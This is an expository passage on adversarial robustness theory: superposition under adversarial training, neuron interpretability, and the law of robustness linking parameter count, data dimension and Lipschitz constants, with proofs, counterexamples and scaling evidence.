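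Another of Elimadi's experiments suggests that fragile data doesn't fully explain why adversarial training drops features. When all 100 features had the same range of values and the same sparsity, adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training at all four levels. None of these features was more fragile than the others in the data, so storing fewer features of any kind must have helped the network, most likely by reducing interference. Elimadi reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the kept ones, but this is weak evidence, because the dropped features' vectors have almost no length and their directions are therefore close to arbitrary.

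The effect also has limits within the toy model. Elimadi left out sparsity levels of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of training dropped most features, and of 0.98 and above, where both kept them all. When features almost never occur together, storing them all does so little harm that adversarial training keeps them.

### Are real networks as tangled as the theory assumes?

Interest in superposition grew partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

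The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an older image classifier that helped inspire the idea of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with newer design features, at the same size and on the same data, and found that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. If networks usually respond to limited room this way, adversarial training might make their features broader without making them overlap less.

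Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but other recent work points the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons in language models add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single dominant role, though some mix unrelated ones. Gorton and Lewis had earlier argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, and Lewis is a co-author of this second paper.

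These findings weaken the case that networks pack unrelated features together at random. They don't rule out overlapping directions, because neurons that each represent one feature can still feed into a narrower layer. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers. The 1,000 class directions can't all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has a clear role.

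Measurements on ordinary inputs also don't show what happens under attack. Superposition works only if overlapping features rarely occur together, so under superposition, too, a neuron should seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once on ordinary text. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sub-networks, its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models can do without a larger share of their neurons but still need more neurons in total for each piece of text. Weak activations may matter little on ordinary inputs, but an attack that exploits interference adds up many small changes.

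## Why does a smooth fit need more parameters in high dimensions?

In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, the effect of adversarial training on a layer's features depended on how large the network was for its task. Size also matters in theory, because fitting data smoothly takes more parameters than just fitting it. If each input has d values, such as the pixels of an image, then memorising n examples takes about n parameters, or about n × d if the function must be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke proved this for a very wide range of networks and data in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021).

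Plain memorisation of n data points generally takes n parameters, because solving n equations generally takes n unknowns. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) gives the example of a straight line, which has two parameters, its slope and its height, and these are enough to fit two points. The number of values in each input doesn't affect this count unless the fit has to be smooth.

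### Sharing a neuron between examples

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer of k neurons. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered n random inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each input is randomly labelled +1 or −1, so the network can only memorise the labels. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that any such network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k).

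Two extreme cases show where the formula comes from. Suppose a single linear neuron has to fit 900 examples in 10,000 dimensions. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost at right angles to each other as seen from the centre, so the neuron can use the weights

**w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y₉₀₀x₉₀₀**

The dot product of w and x₁ is y₁ plus small terms that mostly cancel, and a slight correction to w makes the fit exact. But 900 perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √900 = 30. The length of w is the function's Lipschitz constant, so a neuron that fits 900 examples has a slope of about 30.

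With 900 neurons, each can fit one example. The neuron 10yᵢ × ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) outputs yᵢ at the example xᵢ and zero at every other example, because xᵢ·x is above 0.9 only when x is close to xᵢ. The regions where different neurons are active don't overlap, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 10 however many examples and neurons there are.

Each neuron has about d parameters, so a network needs only about one neuron for every d examples to fit the data if steepness doesn't matter. A smooth fit needs about one neuron per example, which is d times as many. Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on random data of this kind. With one neuron per example, the steepest gradient they measured stayed roughly constant as d grew. With ten neurons for every d examples, it grew roughly in proportion to √d.

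A network with k neurons has p ≈ kd parameters, so √(n/k) is the same as √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke proved that the second formula applies to deep networks too.

### The theorem and its conditions

In its general form, the law of robustness is

**Lipschitz constant ≥ about ε√(nd/p)**

where "about" leaves out constants and logarithms, and ε here measures how much of the noise in the labels the network has fitted. It isn't the perturbation budget. The theorem has four conditions:

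- The network has p parameters of limited size, and a small change to them changes its outputs only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
- The labels are noisy. Even the best possible rule for predicting y from x would have an average squared error of σ², the noise level, and σ² is above zero.
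- The network's average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, so it has done better than the best rule by fitting some of the noise.

When these conditions hold, the bound applies with high probability to every setting of the p parameters at once. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers and again finds that a smooth fit needs about nd parameters.

The limit on the size of the parameters matters because a single very precise number can store many labels. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) notes that ReLU networks can memorise n points with only about √n parameters. For 60,000 coin-toss labels, that is about 245 parameters, each storing about 245 labels in its digits. Bounding the parameters prevents this, and Peter (2026) proves in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that fitting a fixed share of the noise then takes a number of parameters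 proportional to n, up to a logarithmic factor, however steep the function is. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law. For two-layer ReLU networks, however, Shmalo (2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor without limiting the weights, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*.

### Why smooth functions are nearly constant in high dimensions

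Formally, a distribution of d-dimensional inputs satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

**P( |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²))**

The dimension d is in the exponent, so large deviations from the mean quickly become very rare as d grows. For normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1, c is 1. The table gives the limits on how often a function can differ from its mean by 1 or more when d is 784, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit.

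| Lipschitz constant | Share of inputs on which f is at least 1 from its mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁹ |
| 10 | at most 4% |
| 28 | no limit |

The constraint disappears when L reaches about √d, which is 28 here, because a function that steep can vary freely between +1 and −1 from one input to the next.

Height above the equator, for example, is a smooth function on the sphere. It ranges from −1 at the south pole to 1 at the north pole and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But height is just one of 784 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the typical size of a coordinate is only about 1/28, or 0.036. About 99.7% of the sphere lies within 0.11 of the equator, so a random point is almost never near a pole.

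Other smooth functions also concentrate around one value because of Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality. It states that among all regions covering half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when you add every point within a given distance of it. Extending a hemisphere by 0.11 covers more than 99% of the sphere, so extending any other half by 0.11 covers at least as much.

Let f be any function with Lipschitz constant L, and take the half of the sphere where f is at or below its median. At every point within 0.11 of that half, f is at most its median plus 0.11L. The same argument for the upper half gives the matching lower bound. So f stays within 0.11L of its median on about 99.7% of the sphere. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) also derives the concentration of smooth functions as a corollary of Lévy's inequality.

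The factor d in the law comes from this property. For arbitrary distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of only √(n/p).

### The proof for coin-toss labels

The proof works by estimating how likely a single function is to fit the data by chance, and then counting how many functions the network can represent. The argument is simplest when the labels are coin tosses and the network has to fit them exactly.

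Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Suppose that its mean is zero or less. To fit an example with the label +1, it has to be at least 1 above its mean there. Isoperimetry gives this a chance of about e^(−d/L²), leaving out constants. If the mean is above zero, the same argument applies to the examples labelled −1. Whichever label is the difficult one, about half of the examples have it, and the examples are independent of each other. The chances multiply, so

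**chance that f fits all n examples ≈ e^(−nd/L²)**

For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions and a Lipschitz constant of 5, the exponent is about −1.9 million.

Training doesn't choose one function in advance, though. It searches through many functions for one that fits. If there are N of them, all with Lipschitz constants of at most L, the chance that at least one fits can't be more than N times the chance for a single function. Mathematicians call this a union bound:

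**chance that any of the N functions fits ≤ N × e^(−nd/L²) = e^(log N − nd/L²)**

This is extremely small unless log N is at least about nd/L².

A network with continuous parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but we only need to count those that differ noticeably. If each of the p parameters lies between −1 and 1, rounding to the nearest thousandth leaves about 2,000 values per parameter and 2,000^p combinations, whose natural logarithm is about 7.6p. Rounding twice as finely would add only about 0.7p, so log N is roughly p times a factor that changes slowly with the precision of the rounding. This step relies on the first condition, because a small change in the parameters must produce a small change in the function.

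Rounding the parameters might make the function much steeper, so in Peter's version of the proof, the representatives come only from parameter settings that give smooth functions. Rounding also makes each representative fit the data slightly less well than the function it represents, so the full proof has to cover approximate fits.

Putting p in place of log N gives p ≥ nd/L², and solving for L gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

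### When the labels are only partly noise

Real labels mostly follow a rule. Write each label as y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the best possible prediction and z is the noise, which averages to zero. The squared error of a function f on one example is then

**(f − y)² = (f − g)² − 2z(f − g) + z²**

Averaged over the training data, the last term is about σ², and the first can't be negative. So if the average error is only σ² − ε, the average of z(f − g) must be at least ε/2. The rule g is unrelated to the noise, so zg averages to about zero. The average of zf must therefore be at least about ε/2, which means the outputs of f are correlated with the noise.

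In high dimensions, a smooth function f is nearly constant, so it can hardly be correlated with anything. The constant part of f adds nothing to its correlation with the noise, because the noise averages to zero. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the rest of it varies by about L/√d between inputs in d dimensions. Multiplying this variation by the noise gives products with random signs, and their average over n examples is about L/√(nd). With 60,000 examples, 784 dimensions and L = 1, that is about 0.00015.

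A network can do better than this by choosing among its functions. The luckiest of N functions has a correlation about √(log N) times the typical size, or roughly √p times. To fit ε of the noise, the network therefore needs

**L × √(p/(nd)) ≥ about ε**

which is the law of robustness again, now with the factor ε. A network that fits half as much of the noise can be half as steep.

### A construction that nearly reaches the bound

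A lower bound could be too pessimistic, but Bubeck and Sellke show that this one is nearly the best possible. They build a function that places a bump at every training example. In a simple version,

**f(x) = the sum over all examples of yᵢ × max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖)**

Each bump has a height of +1 or −1 at its own example and falls to zero at a distance of 0.5. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.41 apart, and with high probability no two are closer than 1, so the bumps don't overlap. The function fits every label exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, whatever the labels are.

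Specifying the function requires storing the d coordinates and the label of every example, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. The construction therefore matches the law, which requires about nd parameters for a constant Lipschitz constant.

The extra parameters store where each bump belongs. Quanta Magazine attributed them to the large distances between the points, but those distances make a smooth fit possible.

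With fewer parameters, the function can store fewer coordinates of each example. Suppose it stores only 49 of the 784 coordinates and ignores the rest. For 60,000 examples, it needs 60,000 × 50 = 3 million parameters instead of 47 million. Typical distances between examples shrink to √(49/784) = 1/4 of their original length, so the bumps have to be about a quarter as wide and four times as steep. A few pairs end up even closer, which adds a constant factor. The law also gives a value of about 4 for 3 million parameters. By varying the number of stored coordinates, Bubeck and Sellke cover the full trade-off between size and smoothness, down to slightly more than n parameters.

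### The trade-off for 60,000 digits

The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for data of this size, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors and assuming that the network exactly fits labels chosen by coin toss.

| Parameters | Parameters per example | Lipschitz constant, at least |
|---|---|---|
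| 60,000 | 1 | 28 |
| 1 million | 17 | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 167 | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 784 | 1.0 |

Making the function half as steep takes four times as many parameters. More than 47 million parameters would bring little further benefit, because fitting the data requires some steepness. Two examples with opposite labels are typically 1.41 apart and their outputs differ by 2, so the Lipschitz constant can't be much below 1.4 in a network of any size.

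The inputs here have length about 1. With a Lipschitz constant of 28, an input change of length 0.036 could move the output from +1 to 0. But the bound is on the global Lipschitz constant, so the network may still be smooth near its training examples, as kothasuhas points out in *Paper Analysis* (2023).

The figures in the table show how the bound scales and aren't guarantees for a particular network. Peter's version of the theorem has a factor of 1/512 and a logarithm that the table leaves out. Even in the most favourable case, these reduce the 28 in the first row to less than 0.03, which is too weak a bound to be useful for a single network. Neither Peter nor Bubeck and Sellke tried to find the best constants. Real digits are also not random points on a sphere, and they probably vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, which would reduce the number of parameters needed.

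### Small networks can still compute smooth functions

The law limits how smoothly a small network can memorise noise, but a small network can still compute a smooth function. For example, a linear function whose weight vector has length 1 needs only d parameters and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the labels followed such a function exactly, a network with 784 parameters could fit 60,000 or 60 million of them. This doesn't contradict the law, because labels without noise don't meet its third condition.

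Suppose instead that the labels follow a simple rule but one in ten, chosen at random, is wrong. The best prediction is 0.8 for examples that the rule places in class +1 and −0.8 for the others, with an average squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the rule is smooth, a small smooth network can reach this error. To reach an error of zero, a network must also memorise the wrong labels, so ε is 0.36. With 60,000 examples of 784 pixels, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about 10 for a network with 60,000 parameters and 2.5 for one with a million.

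In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, the network was also robust until it began to fit the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large network.

It is harder to determine how often the training loss of real networks falls below the noise level, because nobody knows the noise level of a collection of photographs. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) argues that this is common in computer vision. Vision networks often have a lower loss on their training images than on test images even when they classify the test images almost perfectly, which suggests that they have memorised something beyond the general rule. The paper also suggests a broader reading, in which the noise includes any part of the task that is too hard for a given type of network to learn as a rule. The law could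 then apply even to correctly labelled images, but the theorem itself assumes that the labels are partly random.

### Why distillation doesn't avoid the bound

Distillation, which trains a small network (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher), can't make the student smoother than the law allows, even if the teacher fits noisy data smoothly. The union bound covers every function that the student's parameters can produce, whether those parameters came from ordinary training, a teacher or an exhaustive search.

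Suppose a teacher with 50 million parameters has smoothly memorised 60,000 coin-toss labels. A student with a million parameters can reproduce all of them only if its Lipschitz constant is at least about 6.9.

That failure may do no harm when the labels mostly follow a rule. A student that learns the rule but not the teacher's memorised mistakes can be small, smooth and accurate on new data. Distillation may also help a student get closer to the bound, since ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the smoothest function a network can represent.

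Storing the weights less precisely doesn't help either. A network with p weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16p) possible settings, so log N, where N is the number of functions it can represent, is at most about 11p. Reducing the weights to 4 bits lowers this limit to about 2.8p. With fewer functions to choose from, a smooth fit to noise is less likely.

Pruning removes most of a network's weights, and the pattern of removals, called a mask, can depend on the training data. When it does, the mask stores information about the data, just as the values of the weights do. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of the law that replaces p with an effective parameter count, which is the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the data. Mutual information measures how much the mask reveals about the data.

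For example, pruning a network from 20 million weights to 1 million leaves a choice among about 2^(5.7 million) masks. If the mask were chosen at random, the effective count would be 1 million and the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant would be 6.9, as for any network of that size. If the mask depended on the data as much as possible, the effective count would be about 6.7 million and the limit would fall to 2.6, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is why pruning a network after training works better than pruning it beforehand, when the mask can contain little information about the data. The advantage grows slowly as pruning becomes more severe, since a mask can store at most 5.7 bits per remaining weight when 5% of the weights remain and about 8 bits when 1% remain.

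## When does the law of robustness hold, and when does it fail?

The law of robustness sets a lower limit of about √(nd/p) on the Lipschitz constant of a network that fits its training data. It assumes that the weights have a limited size and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Even when both assumptions hold, the law limits only how smooth such a network can be, so a network with enough parameters can still be steep.

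### Networks with unlimited weights

Bubeck and Sellke built their three-layer counterexample by dividing the sphere into cells according to the signs of the coordinates. In two dimensions there are four cells, and 16 ways to label them with +1 or −1. In d dimensions there are 2^d cells and 2^(2^d) labellings. The network has a smooth version of every labelling built in, and its only adjustable weight selects which one to output.

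With at most about 2^d/100 training examples, at least three quarters are usually alone in their cells. One of the labellings then fits all of those isolated examples, whatever their labels. In 100 dimensions, this works for up to about 10²⁸ examples with a Lipschitz constant of about 100,000, whereas the law would require a constant of about 10¹⁵ for a network with one parameter.

No practical network looks like this. The weight can be as large as 2^(2^d), and the activation function is so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke don't know how to write it down. They leave open whether ReLU networks can violate the law in the same way.

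### Why two-layer ReLU networks obey the law

Shmalo proved the two-layer conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues, up to a logarithmic factor, for all piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The usual proof counts the possible settings of the weights, which is impossible if the weights have no limit, so Shmalo first shows that a smooth function never needs large weights.

A ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so it has a kink along the hyperplane. Shmalo rewrites each neuron as α × ReLU(u·x − t), where u has length 1, and merges neurons that share a hyperplane. Two neurons with coefficients of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 on the same hyperplane cancel out.

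Kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel. Take a point that lies on one neuron's hyperplane but on no other. Close to this point, every other neuron is linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the function's slope by exactly α. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, the slopes on both sides lie between −L and L, so

**|α| ≤ 2L**

For example, the function 1,000 × ReLU(x) − 1,000 × ReLU(x − 0.001) never rises above 1, but its slope between the two kinks is 1,000. Moving the kinks closer together shortens the steep stretch without making it less steep. Large opposing weights therefore make a ReLU function steep somewhere unless the kinks coincide exactly.

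After the rewriting, a smooth function has only small coefficients, and the counting argument works again. For a network with m neurons, it gives a lower bound of about √(n/m) on the Lipschitz constant, ignoring the logarithm. Neurons that repeat an existing hyperplane don't lower this bound.

The argument fails for smooth activation functions. The function 1,000 × tanh(x + 0.001) − 1,000 × tanh(x) also has large opposing coefficients, but its two terms nearly cancel everywhere and the result is smooth. The conjecture is still open for these activations, except in special cases such as a single neuron with many more examples than dimensions. Nobody knows whether the logarithm is necessary either.

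It is also unclear how close two-layer ReLU networks can get to the limit when they have far fewer neurons (m) than examples (n). Bubeck and colleagues' construction for such networks has a Lipschitz constant of order n/m, while the limit is of order √(n/m). With 100 examples per neuron, these are 100 and 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Shmalo also trained ReLU networks on 192 random examples in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that discouraged steepness.

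| Neurons (m) | Steepest slope found | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

The networks stayed above the limit, as the theorem predicts, but having 16 times as many neurons made them only slightly smoother. The experiment can't show whether smoother solutions exist, because training may have failed to find them.

For deeper networks with limited weights, Bubeck and Sellke's limit is √(nd/(Dp)), where D is the number of layers. Taken literally, this means a 100-layer network's limit is one tenth of a one-layer network's. Depth has almost no effect on the limit if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate, and Bubeck and Sellke know of no network that exploits the effect of depth.

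### Data without isoperimetry

A smooth function can fit the training data without storing where each example lies if the inputs come from a fixed list. Suppose each input is one of 10,000 vectors that have a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. A function with a fixed bump at each vector needs 10,000 parameters, which set the heights of the bumps. It can fit nearly all of 1,000 random examples labeled by coin toss, failing only where the same input appears with both labels. It can do this with a Lipschitz constant of 2, although the law would require a constant of about 32.

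This distribution doesn't satisfy isoperimetry, because a smooth function can take completely different values on different inputs. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, but only if there are far fewer components than examples, and here each of the 10,000 vectors is its own component.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* presents its lower bound of √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions as confirming Bubeck and colleagues' conjecture for networks with bounded weights. But the conjectured bound uses the number of neurons in place of p, the number of parameters. Each neuron has about d parameters, so the conjectured bound is higher by a factor of √d.

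The paper also suggests that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and notes that a network with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. But a weaker lower limit on the number of parameters doesn't show that any network that small can fit the data smoothly. On isoperimetric data, the stronger limit still applies.

A second theorem in the paper shows that, for every distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1, a function that fits some of the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. This is because n points in the ball can't all be much more than n^(−1/d) apart, and a function that fits noisy labels has to change quickly between neighbours.

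In two dimensions, 10,000 examples are typically about 0.01 apart, which gives a limit of about 100. In 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.01 for 60,000 examples, and raising it to 2 would take about 10²³⁶ examples. The limit therefore matters only when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. The proven limit is also at least 768 times lower than n^(1/d), even when the labels are pure noise.

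The paper calls this a "curse of big data" and recommends using fewer examples, or adding inputs that spread the examples out, when the dataset is very large for its dimension. That advice makes sense only for a network that fits the noise. More examples make it easier to learn the underlying rule, and a network that learns only the rule doesn't face this limit.

### Pixels and effective dimension

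Bubeck and Sellke point out that if images lie on a lower-dimensional surface with enough positive curvature, such as a sphere, the law holds with the surface's dimension in place of the number of pixels. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet.

A lower dimension reduces the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit but makes crowding worse. The table shows both effects for the 60,000 MNIST digits, leaving out constants. Bubeck and Sellke consider 15 to 150 a plausible range for the effective dimension.

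| Dimension | Parameters for a smooth fit (nd) | Crowding limit (n^(1/d)) |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (all pixels) | 47 million | 1.01 |
| 150 | 9 million | 1.08 |
| 15 | 900,000 | 2.1 |

The law also depends on the size of the surface. On a sphere of radius 0.1, a function has a tenth as much distance over which to change as on a unit sphere, so the law applies as if the sphere had 100 times as many dimensions.

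This makes predictions for real datasets very uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke guess that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundredth of its 200,000 pixel values, which implies that a smooth fit needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. In a comparison they call highly speculative, they suggest that good robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because the robustly trained networks of the time had only 100 million to a billion parameters. But with 40 dimensions and a radius of 1, ImageNet's 14 million images would require only about 560 million, within that range.

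### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because rescaling the scores changes it without changing any decision.

*The Price of Robustness* therefore uses class stability, S, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. The theorem applies to classifiers whose error on the training data is clearly lower than the best error that any classifier in the same set achieves on the whole distribution. These classifiers have fitted some of the noise. If p is at least n and the dimension is high, then, leaving out constants,

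**S ≤ about √(p/(nd))**

For inputs of length 1 in 784 dimensions, this limit is about 0.036 when p equals n. At most one input in ten could then be 0.36 or more from the boundary, or the average distance would exceed the limit. When p reaches nd, the limit is about 1 and no longer restricts the classifier much.

The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance can't change faster than the input moves, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and isoperimetry implies that it is close to its mean for almost all inputs. If the average distance to the boundary is large, almost all inputs are on the same side. A stable classifier therefore gives the same answer for almost all inputs, and it can fit noisy labels only if training selects it from a huge number of candidates.

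For example, a classifier could answer +1 within 0.5 of any training example labelled +1, and −1 everywhere else. On 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions, it would perfectly fit labels chosen by coin toss, and a typical new input would be about 0.8 from the boundary. It would need to store the roughly 30,000 examples labelled +1, or about 24 million numbers, and it would answer −1 to almost every new input. A classifier can be both stable and accurate on two equally common classes only if the classes form separate clusters. The theorem also extends to mixtures of such clusters.

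In the theorem, p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in a finite set. When each weight has limited precision, p is roughly proportional to the number of weights. For continuous weights, the paper proves a similar result using a stricter measure based on the margin between class scores.

### Noise and early stopping

The law requires noisy labels, because a small network may be able to fit noiseless labels by representing a smooth rule exactly. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that versions of the law hold for noiseless labels, but proving them would require studying which functions training finds, not just which ones a network can represent.

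Even a little noise is enough for the law to apply. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If 3.3% of labels were wrong at random in a two-class task, the noise level σ² would be about 0.13. Bubeck and Sellke's sharper version of the law replaces the factor ε, the amount of noise fitted, with ε/σ. For a network with 60,000 parameters that fits all the labels of 60,000 examples with 784 inputs each, this raises the limit from 3.6 to about 10.

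Stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level avoids the limit. Bubeck and Sellke note that Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that early stopping helps in adversarial training.

Stopping at this point doesn't guarantee a smooth network, though, because the average error can equal σ² when the network has fitted some of the noise but has also learned part of the rule wrongly.

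### Robust training error and robust test error

The law relates a network's size to its training error and its Lipschitz constant. In practice, robustness means low error under attack on new examples. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the law and this practical robustness a "fantastic open problem".

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a connection between a network's Lipschitz constant and the gap between its test and training error under attack. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so the noise level σ² is 1, and a network has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and a Lipschitz constant of 2. An attack of length 0.1 can change each output by at most 0.2, so the root-mean-square training error rises from 0.5 to at most 0.7, which makes the squared error at most 0.49. On new examples, no network can have an average squared error below 1. The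 gap under attack is therefore at least 0.51.

In general, if E is the training error without an attack and r is the length of the attack,

**robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√E + Lr)²**

For a given E, a smoother network has a larger guaranteed gap. Extra parameters may let a network memorise noise smoothly, which lowers its training error under attack, but its error on new examples still can't fall below the noise level.

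More and colleagues also use the gap to derive a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. They report that this limit is still of order n^(1/d) across all functions, but depends on the attack length among functions with a small error under attack. This dependence seems to come from the method. In the example above, the guaranteed gap disappears once L reaches 5, so the method can't give a lower limit above 5. The earlier n^(1/d) theorem covers the same functions and has no such ceiling. Neither result involves the number of parameters.

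In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) ask how large a ReLU network must be to classify new examples correctly under attack. They assume well-separated classes and noise-free labels. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Parameters that are enough | Parameters that some datasets require |
|---|---|---|
| Robust on n training examples | nd | √(nd) |
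| Robust on new examples | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Robust on new examples from a k-dimensional surface | exponential in k | exponential in k |

The exponential requirement holds even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. To prove this, Li and colleagues place points on a grid in all but one dimension. In the last dimension, they move each point slightly above or below the middle, depending on its class. Without an attack, a classifier only has to check which side of the middle a point is on.

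An attacker can push every point back to the middle, which removes this information. A robust classifier must then determine the class of each grid point from its position in the other dimensions, where the classes can follow any pattern. Its boundary must pass above some points and below their neighbours. With five grid positions per dimension, there are about 10 million points in 11 dimensions and 95 trillion in 21.

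Li and colleagues conjecture that this explains why real networks have much lower robust accuracy on new images than on training images. Their proof shows only that some datasets are this hard, so it doesn't establish the conjecture. Photographs may follow a much simpler pattern. Handwritten digits apparently do, since an ordinary-sized network can classify over 93% of them with proven robustness.

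### Enough parameters can still give a steep function

Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) demonstrates this with two simplified models of neural networks. Sensitivity here is the length of an input multiplied by the length of the output's gradient at that input, so the result doesn't depend on the scale of the data. The law's limit in these units is again √(nd/p).

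The random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second. As the number of neurons grows, the law's lower limit falls towards zero. But Bombari and colleagues proved that for activations such as tanh, the sensitivity at a typical new input remains at least about n^(1/6) however many neurons there are. For a million examples, that is about 10. The proof assumes high-dimensional data, with well over 10,000 dimensions for a million examples.

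Their other model, the neural tangent kernel, approximates a network as a linear function of its weights near their starting values. If the activation function is even (it gives the same output for x and −x), the model's sensitivity is at most about √(nd/p). The model therefore becomes smooth once it has about nd parameters, the minimum under the law.

In experiments with random features on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, sensitivity also depended on the shape of the activation, and was much higher with tanh than with x², which is even. Both models use ordinary training, so these results don't show whether adversarial training would find a smoother function with the same number of parameters.

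## Do larger networks become more robust in practice?

After the same adversarial training, a larger network is usually more robust than a smaller one. But in some experiments, extra training images helped more than extra parameters.

### The jump on handwritten digits

In a 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a series of small networks on the MNIST digits, each with about four times as many parameters as the one before. The l-infinity budget was 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

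Bubeck and Sellke compared these figures with their law, which requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters for 60,000 images of digits with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. They estimated the observed requirement at 200,000 to 3 million parameters, depending on the accuracy needed, so the two ranges overlap.

They conclude that the law is far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which gives 60,000 parameters here. This conclusion holds if the network must reach 95% robust accuracy. But the sharp jump occurs at 200,000 parameters, about three times the classical figure and a fifth of the law's lowest one, so the classical rule is slightly closer to the jump.

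The jump may also have a different cause. A network that gives every digit the same label has a robust accuracy of about 10%, so the smallest networks had probably failed to learn the task at all. The law concerns networks that fit their training data and become steep as they do so.

### The estimate for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke's estimate that a good robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters comes from the same reasoning, applied to 14 million images. It depends on several leaps, which they acknowledge:

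- The effective dimension is uncertain. Their guess of about 2,000 is 50 times the estimate of 40 that they also cite.
- The noise level of the labels is unknown, so they treat the mistakes that good ordinary models make on new images as the noise.
- The theorem limits steepness in the l2 norm, but the experiments used l-infinity attacks. They believe that a similar law holds for l-infinity, without having proved it.
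- They assume that a network with high robust accuracy on new images also has a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant, the two quantities in the law.

The number of images is also questionable. Researchers usually train robust models on ImageNet-1K, a subset of about 1.28 million images, and 29 of the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel compared used no other training data. With 1.28 million images, the estimate falls to 2.6 billion parameters for 2,000 dimensions and to 51 million for 40 dimensions. Robust networks with more than 51 million parameters already existed in 2021.

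### Size and data on CIFAR-10

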